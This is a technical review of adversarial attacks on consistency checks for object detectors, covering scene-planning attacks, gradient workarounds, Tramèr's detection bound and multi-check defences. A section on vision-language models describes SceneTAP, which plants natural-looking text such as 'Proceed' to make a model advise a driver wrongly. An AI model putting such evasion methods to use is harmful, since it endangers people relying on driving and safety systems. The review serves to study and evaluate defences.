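### Older attacks on detectors

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detection methods they examined. Three used a second neural network to recognise attacks. Three used principal component analysis, which describes data by its main directions of variation. Two compared the statistics of natural and altered images, and two tested whether a label survived blurring or random changes to the network. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, five of the methods gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The detectors that used a second neural network were the least effective.

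One of the ten, kernel density estimation, depends on the predicted label, as SCEME does. It compares features from the classifier's last hidden layer with those of training images that carry that label, and flags inputs whose features are unusual. To attack it, Carlini and Wagner first found an image with the false label, then modified that image to lower its anomaly score while keeping the label. The attack on SCEME follows the same order.

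Evading kernel density estimation on handwritten digits required visibly larger changes, with the average $L_2$ distance rising from 2.05 to 3.81. On small colour photographs, the method failed even against attacks that were not designed to evade it. In four out of five cases, the altered image was scored as more typical of its false label than the original image was of its true label.

An attack that uses a badly chosen formula can make a weak defence look strong. Carlini and Wagner attacked a check based on random changes to the network. They first combined the classifier and the check in one function, and the check still caught 60% of the attacks. They then looked for images that received the false label from many random versions of the network at once, and 98% of those attacks succeeded. A failed attack on SCEME would therefore have been weak evidence that SCEME is safe, but the attack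 succeeded, which is much stronger evidence that it is unsafe.

Tramèr and colleagues had already recommended aiming at a target, by choosing a natural image from another class and altering the input until its internal features match that image's. An attacker could similarly copy the profile of a real TV monitor. The attack on SCEME instead looks for a passing profile close to the input's current one, which is probably easier to reach with small changes.

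*ADC* claims to be the first investigation of adaptive attacks on consistency checks. That claim is too broad, because in 2018 Xiao et al. tried adaptive attacks on their own image check and Yang et al. tried them on their own audio check, which Tramèr et al. circumvented in 2020. The earlier work does not contradict the paper's narrower claim to be the first such investigation for object detection.

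### Do several stages protect CLAP?

Zhu and colleagues predicted that an adaptive attack on CLAP, their check for network traffic, would be "extremely challenging, if possible at all". They argued that most attacks on machine learning target a single model whose gradients the attacker can easily obtain, whereas CLAP passes the gate values of one network to a separate autoencoder.

SCEME has the same structure, and the attack in *ADC*, which two of CLAP's designers worked on, evaded it most of the time. The number of stages is therefore a poor reason to expect a defence to be safe. An attacker can deal with each stage in turn, and the chain rule combines the gradients of any number of differentiable stages.

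Some parts of CLAP are not differentiable. For example, its test of the payload length is either true or false, so a small change to a header usually leaves the result unchanged and gives the attack no gradient to follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes a way round such steps. The attack runs the defence as designed to obtain its answer, but substitutes a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. If a defence rounds 3.4 to 3, the attack can compute the gradient as if the output changed smoothly with the input. The approximation is imperfect, but over many steps it can still lead to an adversarial input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that non-differentiable parts make a defence much harder to evaluate, so the failure of an ordinary gradient attack on CLAP would be weak evidence that CLAP is robust.

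Still, the researchers did not try their attack on CLAP, and network traffic gives the attacker less freedom than a photograph, because a checksum is either right or wrong and can't be adjusted slightly, as a pixel can by one step in 255. The altered packet must also mislead an inspection device that follows fixed rules and provides no loss to minimise, and the server must still respond in the way the attacker needs. These difficulties could make an adaptive attack hard, but they come from the network protocols and would be the same if CLAP were a single neural network.

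The attacker may not need gradients. The easiest adaptation is to use the published evasion strategies that CLAP detects worst, such as putting data in the opening SYN packet. An attacker with a copy of CLAP could also use a search program such as Geneva to generate new packets, keeping those that mislead the inspection device and score low on CLAP. Zhu and colleagues said they would release their code and data, which would make a copy easy to build.

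## Attacks that plan a plausible scene without access to the model

The attack in *ADC* follows gradients through the check or through a close copy of it. An attacker who has neither can still work out in advance which objects would look ordinary together. For example, an attacker who wants a detector to report a pedestrian crossing as a boat could also make it report the nearby stop sign as water, because boats rarely appear beside stop signs.

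The attacker picks a false label for one object, the victim object, and then picks labels for the rest of the scene so that the whole list is plausible. Objects that the attacker relabels or invents to support the false label are called helper objects. The attacker then computes one perturbation that produces the planned list on substitute models, and hopes that it transfers to the real system. This method suits attacks on checks that use only labels, such as SCENE-BERT.

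### Choosing helper objects

In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) plan the scene with statistics from annotated photographs. For each pair of categories, they record how often one appears in photographs that contain the other, how far apart the two usually are, and how large the objects usually are.

The attack picks helper labels at random, in proportion to how often they occur with the false label. In one example, the attacker wants a bird to be labeled as a table. The attack relabels another bird as a chair, then adds a chair where there is nothing. It uses the statistics on distance and size only for added objects, which get an average position and size. A bird relabeled as a chair keeps the position and size of a bird. The attack picks each helper label separately, so the labels may not fit together.

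The attack tries its plans in turn, starting with one that changes only the victim object. If the target system doesn't output the false label, the attack adds a helper, computes a new perturbation and tries again. It uses the system's output only to decide when to stop. The attack needs at most five helpers and six queries, whereas other black-box attacks often need hundreds or thousands of queries.

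Cai and colleagues used 500 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 500 from COCO, each with two to six objects. The false label was always a category absent from the photograph. They computed the perturbations on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together, then tested them on six other detectors. The table gives the average fooling rate over those six, in percent, and the limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel value.

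| Data and limit | Victim object only | Random helpers | Helpers chosen by context |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, 10 | 17.6 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| PASCAL VOC, 20 | 28.9 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| PASCAL VOC, 30 | 34.5 | 45.8 | 51.0 |
| COCO, 10 | 10.5 | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| COCO, 20 | 18.6 | 27.9 | 30.4 |
| COCO, 30 | 21.8 | 31.4 | 34.9 |

Helpers chosen by context raise the fooling rate by 7 to 17 percentage points over attacking the victim object alone. Random helpers achieve between half and four fifths of that gain, so choosing them by context adds only 2.5 to 5.4 points. Random helpers probably do this well partly because attacks with helpers get several attempts, while the attack on the victim object alone apparently got one.

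These results also don't show whether the attack can evade a check, because the experiment didn't include one. An attack counted as successful if the victim object received the false label, whatever else the detector reported. The helpers were meant to make the false label transfer better, on the theory that a detector is more likely to report a table when it also finds chairs. *ContextShift* reports that varying the surroundings of objects during training makes detectors less dependent on context, so helpers should be less useful against a detector trained that way.

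The attacker doesn't need the defender's data to learn which objects go together. For the 20 categories that PASCAL VOC and COCO share, co-occurrence statistics from the two datasets have an average correlation of 0.90. However, both datasets are collections of everyday photographs, and images from a warehouse or a hospital might have quite different statistics.

### A single attempt with no queries

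*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) allows the attacker one attempt and no feedback, because an operator may notice repeated testing of a system. It also adds a consistency check that accepts a list of objects if every pair of labels has appeared together in at least one training photograph.

This check is much weaker than SCEME. It ignores appearance, position and size, and it treats a pair that occurred once the same as one that occurred a thousand times. A defender can require a minimum count, but the check remains a yes-or-no test of pairs.

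Many plans can pass such a check, so the attacker estimates beforehand which label changes are likely to work. For each pair of categories $a$ and $b$, the attacker tries to turn objects of category $a$ into $b$ on a substitute model and records the success rate $M(a,b)$. Cai and colleagues call the resulting table a perturbation success probability matrix. For every other object in the scene, with true label $a$, the attack picks

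$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{b \in T} M(a,b),$$

where $T$ is the set of labels that occur with the false label. An object may also keep its own label. In one successful attack, a sofa became a bicycle and a chair became a person, while the TV monitor stayed as it was.

The formula compares each helper with the false label but not with the other helpers. If the false label is "person", both "boat" and "oven" might qualify, even if no training photograph shows a boat with an oven. The formula therefore guarantees a consistent plan only when there is a single helper, although the paper says that the procedure ensures consistency.

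The experiments again used 500 photographs from each dataset. The substitute model was Faster R-CNN, and the targets were RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox. An attack succeeded only if the victim object received the false label and the complete list passed the check. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the three targets.

| Plan | VOC, limit 10: substitute | VOC, limit 10: targets | VOC, limit 30: substitute | VOC, limit 30: targets | COCO, limit 10: substitute | COCO, limit 10: targets | COCO, limit 30: substitute | COCO, limit 30: targets |
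|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels for all other objects | 30.4 | 15.7 | 35.4 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 14.1 | 55.4 | 25.6 |
| Victim object only | 48.2 | 16.3 | 66.2 | 35.7 | 47.2 | 13.7 | 68.4 | 24.7 |
| Labels from $T$, chosen at random | 65.2 | 23.0 | 91.6 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 17.2 | 81.0 | 33.8 |
| Labels from $T$, chosen with the matrix | 70.6 | 26.3 | 93.0 | 53.5 | 58.2 | 19.4 | 82.8 | 36.1 |

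Planning the scene clearly helps. The paper mainly compares planned attacks with ones that use random labels, a weak baseline, but planned attacks also beat attacks that change only the victim object. Most of the benefit comes from choosing labels that fit the victim object's false label. The matrix adds only 1.4 to 6.2 points, and it takes a lot of work because the attacker needs a new one for every substitute model and perturbation limit.

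The table also shows that the check is lenient. On PASCAL VOC with a limit of 10, an attack that changed only the victim object fooled Faster R-CNN and passed the check in 48.2% of attempts. Ordinary miscategorisation attacks did the same against SCEME in about 19% of attempts, with the same dataset and limit. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the photographs and attack settings differed.

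An attacker who can query the target soon makes up for a lack of planning. On PASCAL VOC with a limit of 10, the zero-query attack with the matrix did better than an attack that made one query and added one helper, but worse than one that made two queries. JPEG compression at quality 95, a mild setting, cut the zero-query attack's average success rate on the three targets from 26.3% to 17.4%. A system that compresses its images anyway would therefore stop about a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Cai and colleagues call the attack resilient to compression because it still did better than its rivals.

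Whether an attack succeeds may depend more on how closely the substitute model resembles the target than on how strong the check is. In *ADC*'s gray-box test, where the two models had the same design, most miscategorisation attacks succeeded despite the stricter check.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the attacker the defender's data distribution, list of categories and definition of context. An attacker who plans with co-occurrence counts might do worse against a check that learns context from pixels, a question they left for later work.

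### Copying the layout of a real photograph

An attacker can evade a co-occurrence check by giving every object the same false label, such as "boat", because boats do appear with other boats. *GLOW* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that these scenes passed such a check about as often as carefully planned ones. It therefore introduced an attack that also uses the typical position and size of objects. A traffic light, for example, usually appears higher in an image than a car and has a smaller box.

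GLOW copies its labels from a real photograph with a similar arrangement:

1. It collects annotated photographs that contain the false label.
2. For each photograph, it measures how well an object with that label overlaps the victim object's box. This gives the score $s_1$.
3. It pairs the remaining boxes in the two images so that their positions and shapes differ as little as possible. The remaining difference is $s_2$.
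4. It picks the photograph with the highest value of $s_1 - 0.5\,s_2$ and copies its labels, provided that more than 95% of the objects have a partner.

The attacker doesn't have to name a victim object. If the attacker only wants an apple to appear somewhere, GLOW chooses the existing box whose position and size are most typical of apples.

Bao and colleagues measured consistency in two ways. The co-occurrence test again rejects any list containing two labels that never occur together. The layout test requires more than half of the reported objects to match the labels and positions of objects in a single annotated photograph. The table shows the percentage of attacks on a named object that transferred to an unknown detector, with a limit of 30. The lower figure in each range is for false labels distant in meaning from the objects in the scene, and the higher figure is for labels close in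 meaning.

| Plan | COCO, co-occurrence test | COCO, both tests | VOC, co-occurrence test | VOC, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim object only | 8–23 | 1–3 | 13–27 | 4–13 |
| Same label for every object | 21–38 | 1–3 | 10–31 | 4–11 |
| Helpers chosen by co-occurrence | 18–34 | 1–2 | 8–30 | 3–11 |
| GLOW | 21–35 | 2–4 | 11–33 | 5–18 |

The COCO results come from 3,792 photographs, with Faster R-CNN as the substitute and DETR as the target. For PASCAL VOC, Bao and colleagues used 500 photographs, computed the attacks on Faster R-CNN and YOLO, and tested them on RetinaNet.

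GLOW has the highest success rates when an attack must pass both tests, but on COCO at most 4% of its attempts succeeded. With a limit of 10, at most 1% did. The paper's claim of about 30% average improvement is relative, and on COCO the transferred attacks improved by only about one percentage point.

The layout test favours GLOW, because GLOW works by matching boxes to annotated photographs. Bao and colleagues also asked three people to compare pairs of results, who generally preferred GLOW's. However, these people judged only the boxes and labels, and each result appeared next to the real layout it most resembled, which encouraged them to judge much as the layout test does. Bao and colleagues also report no false positive rate for the layout test, which might reject many genuine photographs with unusual arrangements.

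### Why the most plausible plan may not be the best

Each extra label in the plan is another change that must transfer. Suppose a photograph shows a car, a road sign and a bench, and the attacker wants the car to become a boat. Suppose also that the probability of transfer is 0.5 for this change, 0.6 for turning the sign into a bird, and 0.4 for turning the bench into a surfboard. If the changes are independent, the attacker can multiply the probabilities of the changes in a plan to get the probability that the whole plan transfers. The plausibility score is the probability that the check accepts the planned list of labels.

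| Plan (invented figures) | Transfer probability | Plausibility score | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat, sign, bench | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Boat, bird, bench | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Boat, bird, surfboard | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.11 |

The plan with the surfboard is the most plausible, but leaving the bench alone nearly doubles the chance of success. A stricter check can reverse this. If it accepts the three lists with probabilities 0.05, 0.20 and 0.90, the chances of success become 0.025, 0.06 and 0.108, and the surfboard is worth adding. The attacker therefore needs to know roughly how strict the check is, which is hard to learn without queries.

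Neither published method makes this trade-off. GLOW picks the plan with the best layout score without estimating whether it will transfer. The zero-query attack checks only whether a helper label is allowed, then picks the change most likely to work.

Real attacks also break the example's assumptions. A single perturbation makes all the changes, so the changes may succeed or fail together. A plan can also work when part of it fails. In one test, an attack tried to turn a dog, a sofa, a cat and a person into boats. The target detector reported two boats and missed the cat and the person, but the attack succeeded because a list of two boats is consistent. In other cases, the victim object disappeared, or a horse that was meant to become a cat became a sheep.

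Those disappearances suggest that an attacker could also plan to hide objects. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) tested attacks that query the detector, under one very small $L_2$ limit. The attacks hid an object in 1.9% to 4.4% of cases but changed its label in at most 0.6%. If hiding is generally easier than relabeling, an attacker could hide the road sign instead of turning it into a bird, and a label-only check would probably not detect the change.

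### Transfer to newer detectors

Many newer detectors use transformers, and some have no region proposals or anchors for an attack to target. According to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), earlier research found that perturbations transfer readily among variants of the transformer detector DETR, but far less well to Faster R-CNN.

*AdvSerial* (2026) found a similar difference between detector types in physical attacks on pedestrian detection. Patches designed on YOLO models fooled Faster R-CNN in 4% to 30% of cases, while patches designed on Deformable DETR fooled YOLO models in about 74%. But *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions, so transfer evidently depends on the attack method as well as the detectors.

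A planned scene is probably harder to transfer than these patches, because it has to make the detector output a particular false label, and often several, while the patches only have to stop it from finding people. The attacker's choice of substitute model may therefore matter more than small improvements in the plan.

### Plausible scenes for vision-language models

A vision-language model can read words in an image, so an attacker can mislead it with text instead of altered pixels. Earlier text attacks were conspicuous because they put the text in the centre or the margin. *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to plan text that looks natural. Given an image, a question and the correct answer, the language model chooses a wrong answer and a suitable surface, such as a sign or a wall. An image generator then writes the text there. In a street scene with people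 crossing, for example, the word "Proceed" can make a vision-language model advise a driver to go on instead of slowing down.

Cao and colleagues first tested which wrong answers work best, on LLaVA-1.5 with 100 image-question pairs. Answers that suited both the question and the picture had the highest success rate. For example, when the question is what someone has on their wrist, "bracelet" suits both, "tattoo" suits only the question, and "bench" suits only the picture. Plausible wording therefore helps the attack, whereas each extra helper object makes a planned scene harder to produce. Keeping the scene realistic still restricts the attacker, because natural surfaces limit the length and position of the text. The attacker must also know roughly what question someone will ask.

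The attack also misled GPT-4o, including when the text was printed and placed in real scenes. It is designed to look plausible so that people don't notice it, which is a different goal from passing an automatic check.

*Do Not Leave a Gap* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2026) presents an attack that hides an object from a vision-language model by making the features of the object's region resemble the background. Earlier attacks suppressed those features, and the model often filled the gap with an object that wasn't there. The new attack matches the features' average and spread to those of the background, pulls each feature towards a weighted average of background features, and keeps the rest of the image stable. It preserved up to 86% of the other objects and reduced invented objects by up to a factor of three compared with attacks that suppress attention. It requires the model's parameters, so an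 attacker who can't inspect the target system would need a good substitute model.

A vision-language model may also make a false object plausible without any planning by the attacker. In an example from *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025), the attack aimed for a dog lying on a bed with a pillow on top of it. GPT-4 instead described a small dog curled up on the red cushion of a tiled bench, apparently fitting the false dog into the existing scene.

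### What a physical attacker can change

The label plans above all depend on digital changes to the whole image, which an attacker with a printed patch can rarely make. *ARMOR* (2026) considers an attacker who wants to hide a car from an aerial detector. This attacker can put a patch on the car's roof but cannot alter the rest of the scene, and so cannot relabel other objects to support the attack.

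The attacker can still add an object to the scene. *SABER* (2025) places a specially textured three-dimensional object near a vehicle to disrupt detectors used for driving. It attributes the effect to the detectors relying too heavily on what they have learned about surroundings. It might be even simpler to use an ordinary object. To make a false table look plausible, an attacker could put a real chair beside it, and most detectors would recognise the chair without any perturbation. The papers on label plans don't test this.

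A plausible list from one model may also conflict with another model's output. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a road test with a printed stop sign designed to fool an object detector. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but a second model in the same car, which outlines each object, still found it. The defence used this disagreement to detect the attack. No choice of helper labels for the object detector alone would have removed the disagreement.

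## What makes a consistency check harder to evade

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an altered input is almost as hard as labelling it correctly, if computing time is ignored. Researchers have often assumed that detection is easier because a check only has to flag the input.

### From a robust check to a robust classifier

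The proof concerns a protected classifier, which combines a classifier with a check and either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and does not mislabel any input within $\epsilon$ of $x$. It may reject the altered inputs but not $x$ itself, so a protected classifier that rejects everything is not robust.

Anyone who has such a system can build an ordinary classifier from it, one that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered input $\hat{x}$, the new classifier works as follows:

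1. It runs the protected classifier on $\hat{x}$ and outputs the label, if there is one.
2. If the protected classifier rejects $\hat{x}$, it searches every input within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the protected classifier accepts, and outputs that input's label.

Suppose an image has a single pixel with the value 100, and $\epsilon = 8$. An attacker changes the pixel to 104, and the protected classifier rejects it. The search then looks for an accepted value from 100 to 108. There is at least one, because the protected classifier accepts the original value. If the search finds 107 first, the label is still correct, because 107 is within 8 of the original and the protected classifier gives no wrong label in that range. In general, the attacker moves at most $\epsilon/2$ from $x$ and the search moves at most another $\epsilon/2$, so the result lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

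The same idea appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect some number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ becomes a protected classifier that is robust at $\epsilon$ if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$. The option to reject therefore lets a defender cover twice the distance, but no more.

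The search is too slow for real images. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can move up or down by up to 4, there are $9^{3072}$ candidates, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A gradient-based search would be faster but might miss the accepted inputs.

### What strong detection claims imply

A robust classifier built from a detector would be surprising even if it were slow. Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness, which seems to be limited by a lack of training data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, adversarial training already makes networks resist every attack on the images they trained on, but not on new ones. Building the classifier from a detector requires no additional training data, so a claim to detect attacks at distance 8 deserves as much suspicion as a claim to classify them correctly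 at distance 4.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detection methods, and the claimed results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. Feature Squeezing, one of the baselines in the SCEME tests, implied 67% accuracy under attack on large photographs at an $L_2$ distance of 0.5, where the best classifier reached 54%. A detector by Miller et al. (2019) implied 75% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 1.45, compared with 30% for the best classifier. None of the detection papers claimed such a classification breakthrough, and later attacks, including those of Carlini and Wagner, broke several of the methods.

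Even an evaluation with adaptive attacks can fail the test. Raghuram et al. (2021) reported that their detector missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 4, with 20% false positives, and that the classifier was wrong on 5% of clean images. Even if none of these errors overlap, the system is right at least 100 − 19 − 20 − 5 = 56% of the time. The best classifier at a distance of 2 was right 10% of the time. They also claimed success on handwritten digits at a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

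Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, fit the theory closely. One certified classifier is right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images when each pixel value can change by up to 4, and a certified detector reaches 37% when the limit is 8. With the limits doubled to 8 and 16, the classifier reaches 33% and the detector 32%.

Most context checks in vision can't be put to this test because their designers reported only ROC-AUC, from which Tramèr could not derive a useful bound. They are also meant to catch fewer errors. The theorem concerns a system that never accepts a wrong label, whereas SCENE-BERT, for example, isn't supposed to catch a bus relabelled as a car. But the construction still works for a narrower set of errors. If a check rejected every altered image within $\epsilon$ in which a car had become a TV monitor, the same search would produce a classifier that never mistook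 a car for a TV monitor at $\epsilon/2$. A check that catches only out-of-context errors is therefore easier to build only to the extent that a classifier that avoids those errors is easier to build.

The theorem does not cover adversarial patches. It applies only to distances that obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the size of two changes combined is never more than the sum of their separate sizes. Patches are usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels they change, and this measure violates the inequality. The limit on detecting stickers and posters could therefore be different.

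### When three checks are better than one

A defender who can't build one strong check might combine several weak ones. Suppose attacks pass each of three checks 90% of the time. The share that passes all three depends on whether the checks catch the same attacks.

| Relation between the checks (invented figures) | Share of attacks that pass all three |
|---|---|
| No attack is caught by more than one check | 70% |
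| Failures are independent | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% |
| All three catch the same attacks | 90% |

Adding two checks to the first raises the detection rate by 17 percentage points if the checks fail independently, but doesn't raise it at all if they catch the same attacks. Even if they fail independently, a defender would need 44 checks this weak to let through less than 1% of attacks.

A defender can measure the checks' independence only on a particular set of attacks, and an attacker doesn't have to draw from that set. Suppose the three checks are much stronger, so that a random perturbation passes each one 10% of the time, independently. Only one perturbation in 1,000 passes all three. But an attacker with a copy of the system can try 5,000 perturbations in private, with a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that passes all three. The attacker then submits only that one to the real system,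 where all three checks fail together.

Joint optimisation, which *ADC* used against SCEME, searches faster because it moves the input towards passing every check at once. Adding checks helps against this method if a change that satisfies one check tends to violate another. Ideally, no perturbation within the attacker's limit would satisfy them all.

### Logical rules over several models

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, tried to get different evidence by giving models different tasks. Their system, KEMLP, has a main network that recognises traffic signs and 18 auxiliary models that recognise features such as an octagonal border, an arrow or the digits of a speed limit. Written rules connect the models' answers. A permissive rule gives a sufficient condition ("if the border is octagonal, it is a stop sign"),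 and a preventative rule gives a necessary one ("if it is a stop sign, the border is octagonal").

KEMLP uses the rules to correct the label instead of raising an alarm. It adds up the weights of the statements that each possible answer satisfies, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total. In the invented example below, an attack makes the main network call a speed limit sign a stop sign, but the octagon model correctly finds no octagon.

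| Statement | Weight | If the answer is "stop" | If the answer is "not stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer agrees with the main network | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| An octagon implies a stop sign | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A stop sign implies an octagon | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **3** | **4** |

The probability of "stop" is $e^3/(e^3 + e^4) \approx 0.27$, so KEMLP overrules the main network. The permissive rule makes no difference here because there is no octagon.

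KEMLP also comes with a guarantee. In its simplest form, the main network is always right on benign inputs and always wrong on altered ones, the two answers are equally common, and there are $n$ rules of each type. Let $a$ be the rate at which an auxiliary model supports the right answer when its rule applies, and $b$ the rate at which it gives the same evidence when it shouldn't. For the permissive octagon rule, $a$ is how often the model finds an octagon on stop signs, and $b$ is how often it finds one on other signs. The share of correct answers is then at least

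$$1 - e^{-n(a-b)^2}.$$

Gürel and colleagues print $2n$ in the exponent, but it should be $n$, because the inequality they use gives $n$ when $2n$ auxiliary models vote. With the corrected exponent, if $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, five rules of each type guarantee about 96% accuracy and ten guarantee 99.8%.

The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent given the true label and whether the input is an attack. It also takes $a$ and $b$ as fixed, with $a$ greater than $b$ even under attack. A perturbation aimed at several models at once can break both assumptions by making the models fail together and lowering $a$ until the evidence is worthless. The guarantee therefore holds for a given population of attacks but not for new ones an attacker may invent.

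The experiments used 12 types of German traffic sign. To simplify the images for the auxiliary models, a conventional algorithm cuts the sign out of the background, and KEMLP then keeps either the border or the outlines of the contents. These steps often still worked on images that fooled the main network. On 40 stop signs with digitally added stickers, accuracy was 5% for an ordinary network and 87.5% with the rules. The next table shows accuracy, in percent, when an attack could change every pixel.

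| Largest change to a pixel value | Attack on the main network: network alone | Attack on the main network: KEMLP | Attack on a copy of KEMLP: network alone | Attack on a copy of KEMLP: KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 99.38 | 98.28 | 99.38 | 98.28 |
| 4 | 67.31 | 85.39 | 81.17 | 89.76 |
| 8 | 43.13 | 71.76 | 60.52 | 76.18 |
| 16 | 13.50 | 48.89 | 37.60 | 56.07 |
| 32 | 3.63 | 26.13 | 24.28 | 37.50 |

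The rules help at every limit and lower accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point. Gürel and colleagues call the first attack white-box, but it follows only the main network's gradients. They did not attack all 19 models directly, because parts of the system aren't differentiable. Their closest attempt was to train a single network to imitate KEMLP's answers and attack that network. This attack did less damage to KEMLP than the one that ignored the rules, so it is weak evidence of how KEMLP would fare against an attacker who targets every part of the system. A better test would use smooth approximations of the non-differentiable steps, which is the standard workaround. Gürel and colleagues also chose the training mixture that gave the best results for each group of attacks, though KEMLP still beat the other defences with one fixed mixture.

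Rules give the least protection where signs look alike. Signs for limits of 20, 50 and 120 have the same border, so no border rule can distinguish them. Only the model that recognises digits provides auxiliary evidence, so an attacker who wants to change 50 to 120 has to fool two models instead of 19. Rules also take work to write. Gürel and colleagues needed 24 for 12 signs and left out the other 31 types in the dataset to save effort.

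### One network with several tasks

Another way to make an attacker's goals conflict is to train a network for several tasks. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that, for example, label every pixel and estimate how far away it is. It measures vulnerability by the size of the gradient of the average loss over all tasks, which approximates how much damage a very small perturbation can do.

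If the tasks' gradients point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and vulnerability falls as $1/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ tasks. With related tasks, less cancels. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation $\rho$, the formula that Mao and colleagues derive simplifies to

$$\text{vulnerability} \propto \sqrt{\frac{1 + (M-1)\rho}{M}}.$$

| Number of tasks | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 1$ |
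|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

With a correlation of 0.5, most of the benefit comes from the first few tasks, and adding more never lowers vulnerability below 0.71. High correlation is likely in practice because the networks share one set of features across all tasks.

The measured gains were small. On street scenes, an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 4 reduced the mIOU of the pixel labels from 48.58% to 10.15% in a network trained only to label pixels. A network that also learned to rebuild the image scored 11.22% under attack. An attack on several tasks at once left the mIOU at 15.75% in a larger single-task network and 16.36% in a three-task network, although the error in estimated distance fell more clearly, from 6.81 to 5.81. On indoor scenes, Mao and colleagues trained 110 combinations of a main task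 and an auxiliary task. Under attack, 90 of them did better than a network trained on the main task alone, and the average improvement was about 10% of the original score.

These networks are a little harder to fool, but they don't detect attacks on their own. A defender can detect an attack by comparing outputs, as in the road test with the printed stop sign. The theorem concerns attacks that do as much damage as possible in any direction, whereas an attacker who wants to pass the comparison must make the outputs change in matching ways. Shared features might make that easier, since the perturbation that turns a pedestrian into road in one output could also flatten the pedestrian in the distance estimate.

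### Surviving one corrupted source

Separate sensors share less than separate tasks in one network, but combining sensors doesn't automatically make a system safer. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) found that standard models with three kinds of input were vulnerable to an attack on any single input, so adding a sensor to such a model also gives attackers another input to target.

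*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* proposes changing the step that combines the input sources and training it to use their agreement, so that one corrupted source has less influence. The defence suits models that process each source separately for some time before combining them. The paper reports that in tests on action recognition in kitchen videos, object detection on roads and sentiment analysis, the defence improved robustness without the loss of performance on clean data that adversarial training of the whole network often causes.

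A check that compares sources depends on the attacker controlling only one of them. Suppose the camera shows an empty road while lidar and radar both detect a pedestrian. With three sensors, the system can identify the camera as the outlier and ignore it. With only two, it could detect the disagreement but not which sensor was wrong. If the attacker corrupts both the camera and the lidar so that they agree, a system that follows the majority will discard the radar's correct reading. PercepGuard similarly detected fewer attacks when the attacker controlled more than the camera.

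This assumption is easier to defend than KEMLP's assumption that errors are independent, because an engineer can investigate what an attacker would need to reach two sensors at once. There is no comparable way to investigate whether two neural networks that read the same pixels will fail together.

### Context as a point of attack

The objects in a single photograph are similar to several sensors, because they are in different places and an attacker may control only one. But if a model uses distant objects as evidence, an attacker can also influence it from more places. Saha and colleagues attacked YOLO this way with patches. A defender who guards only the area around the stop sign would miss such a patch on a distant wall.

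Saha and colleagues found that limiting a detector's use of spatial context during training made it more robust to these patches. Limiting context in the same way would remove evidence from a consistency check such as SCEME, which compares each region with all the others.

In the invented street photographs from the start of this report, stop signs and speed limit signs were equally common, but a crossing was 32 times as probable beside a stop sign as beside a speed limit sign. A crossing was absent from 20% of the photographs with a stop sign and 97.5% of those with a speed limit sign. Suppose that stickers make the detector call a stop sign a speed limit sign, and that the check also counts missing objects as evidence.

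| What the check can use | Evidence about the sign |
|---|---|
| The crossing | 32 to 1 for a stop sign |
| Nothing, because the crossing is out of reach | 1 to 1 |
| The scene after the attacker hides the crossing | about 5 to 1 for a speed limit sign |

Corrupted context is worse than no context because it makes the check support the false label. An attacker can't use the crossing to defeat a check that cannot use it, but that check also misses an attacker who only puts stickers on the sign.

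One way to ease this conflict is to have the network that labels the sign use only the area around it, while a separate check uses the whole scene. A distant patch could then cause a false alarm but could not change the label. To get a false label past the check, the attacker would have to alter the sign and hide the crossing, which may be possible in a digital image but is much harder on a real street.

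Using more clues would also make the check harder to evade. If a second clue were as strong as the crossing and independent of it, the evidence would still favour a stop sign by about 6.6 to 1 after an attacker hid the crossing. But clues in a street scene are rarely independent. Pedestrians waiting at the kerb are further evidence of a crossing, but they add little once the check has found the crossing, and a patch large enough to hide one may also hide the other.
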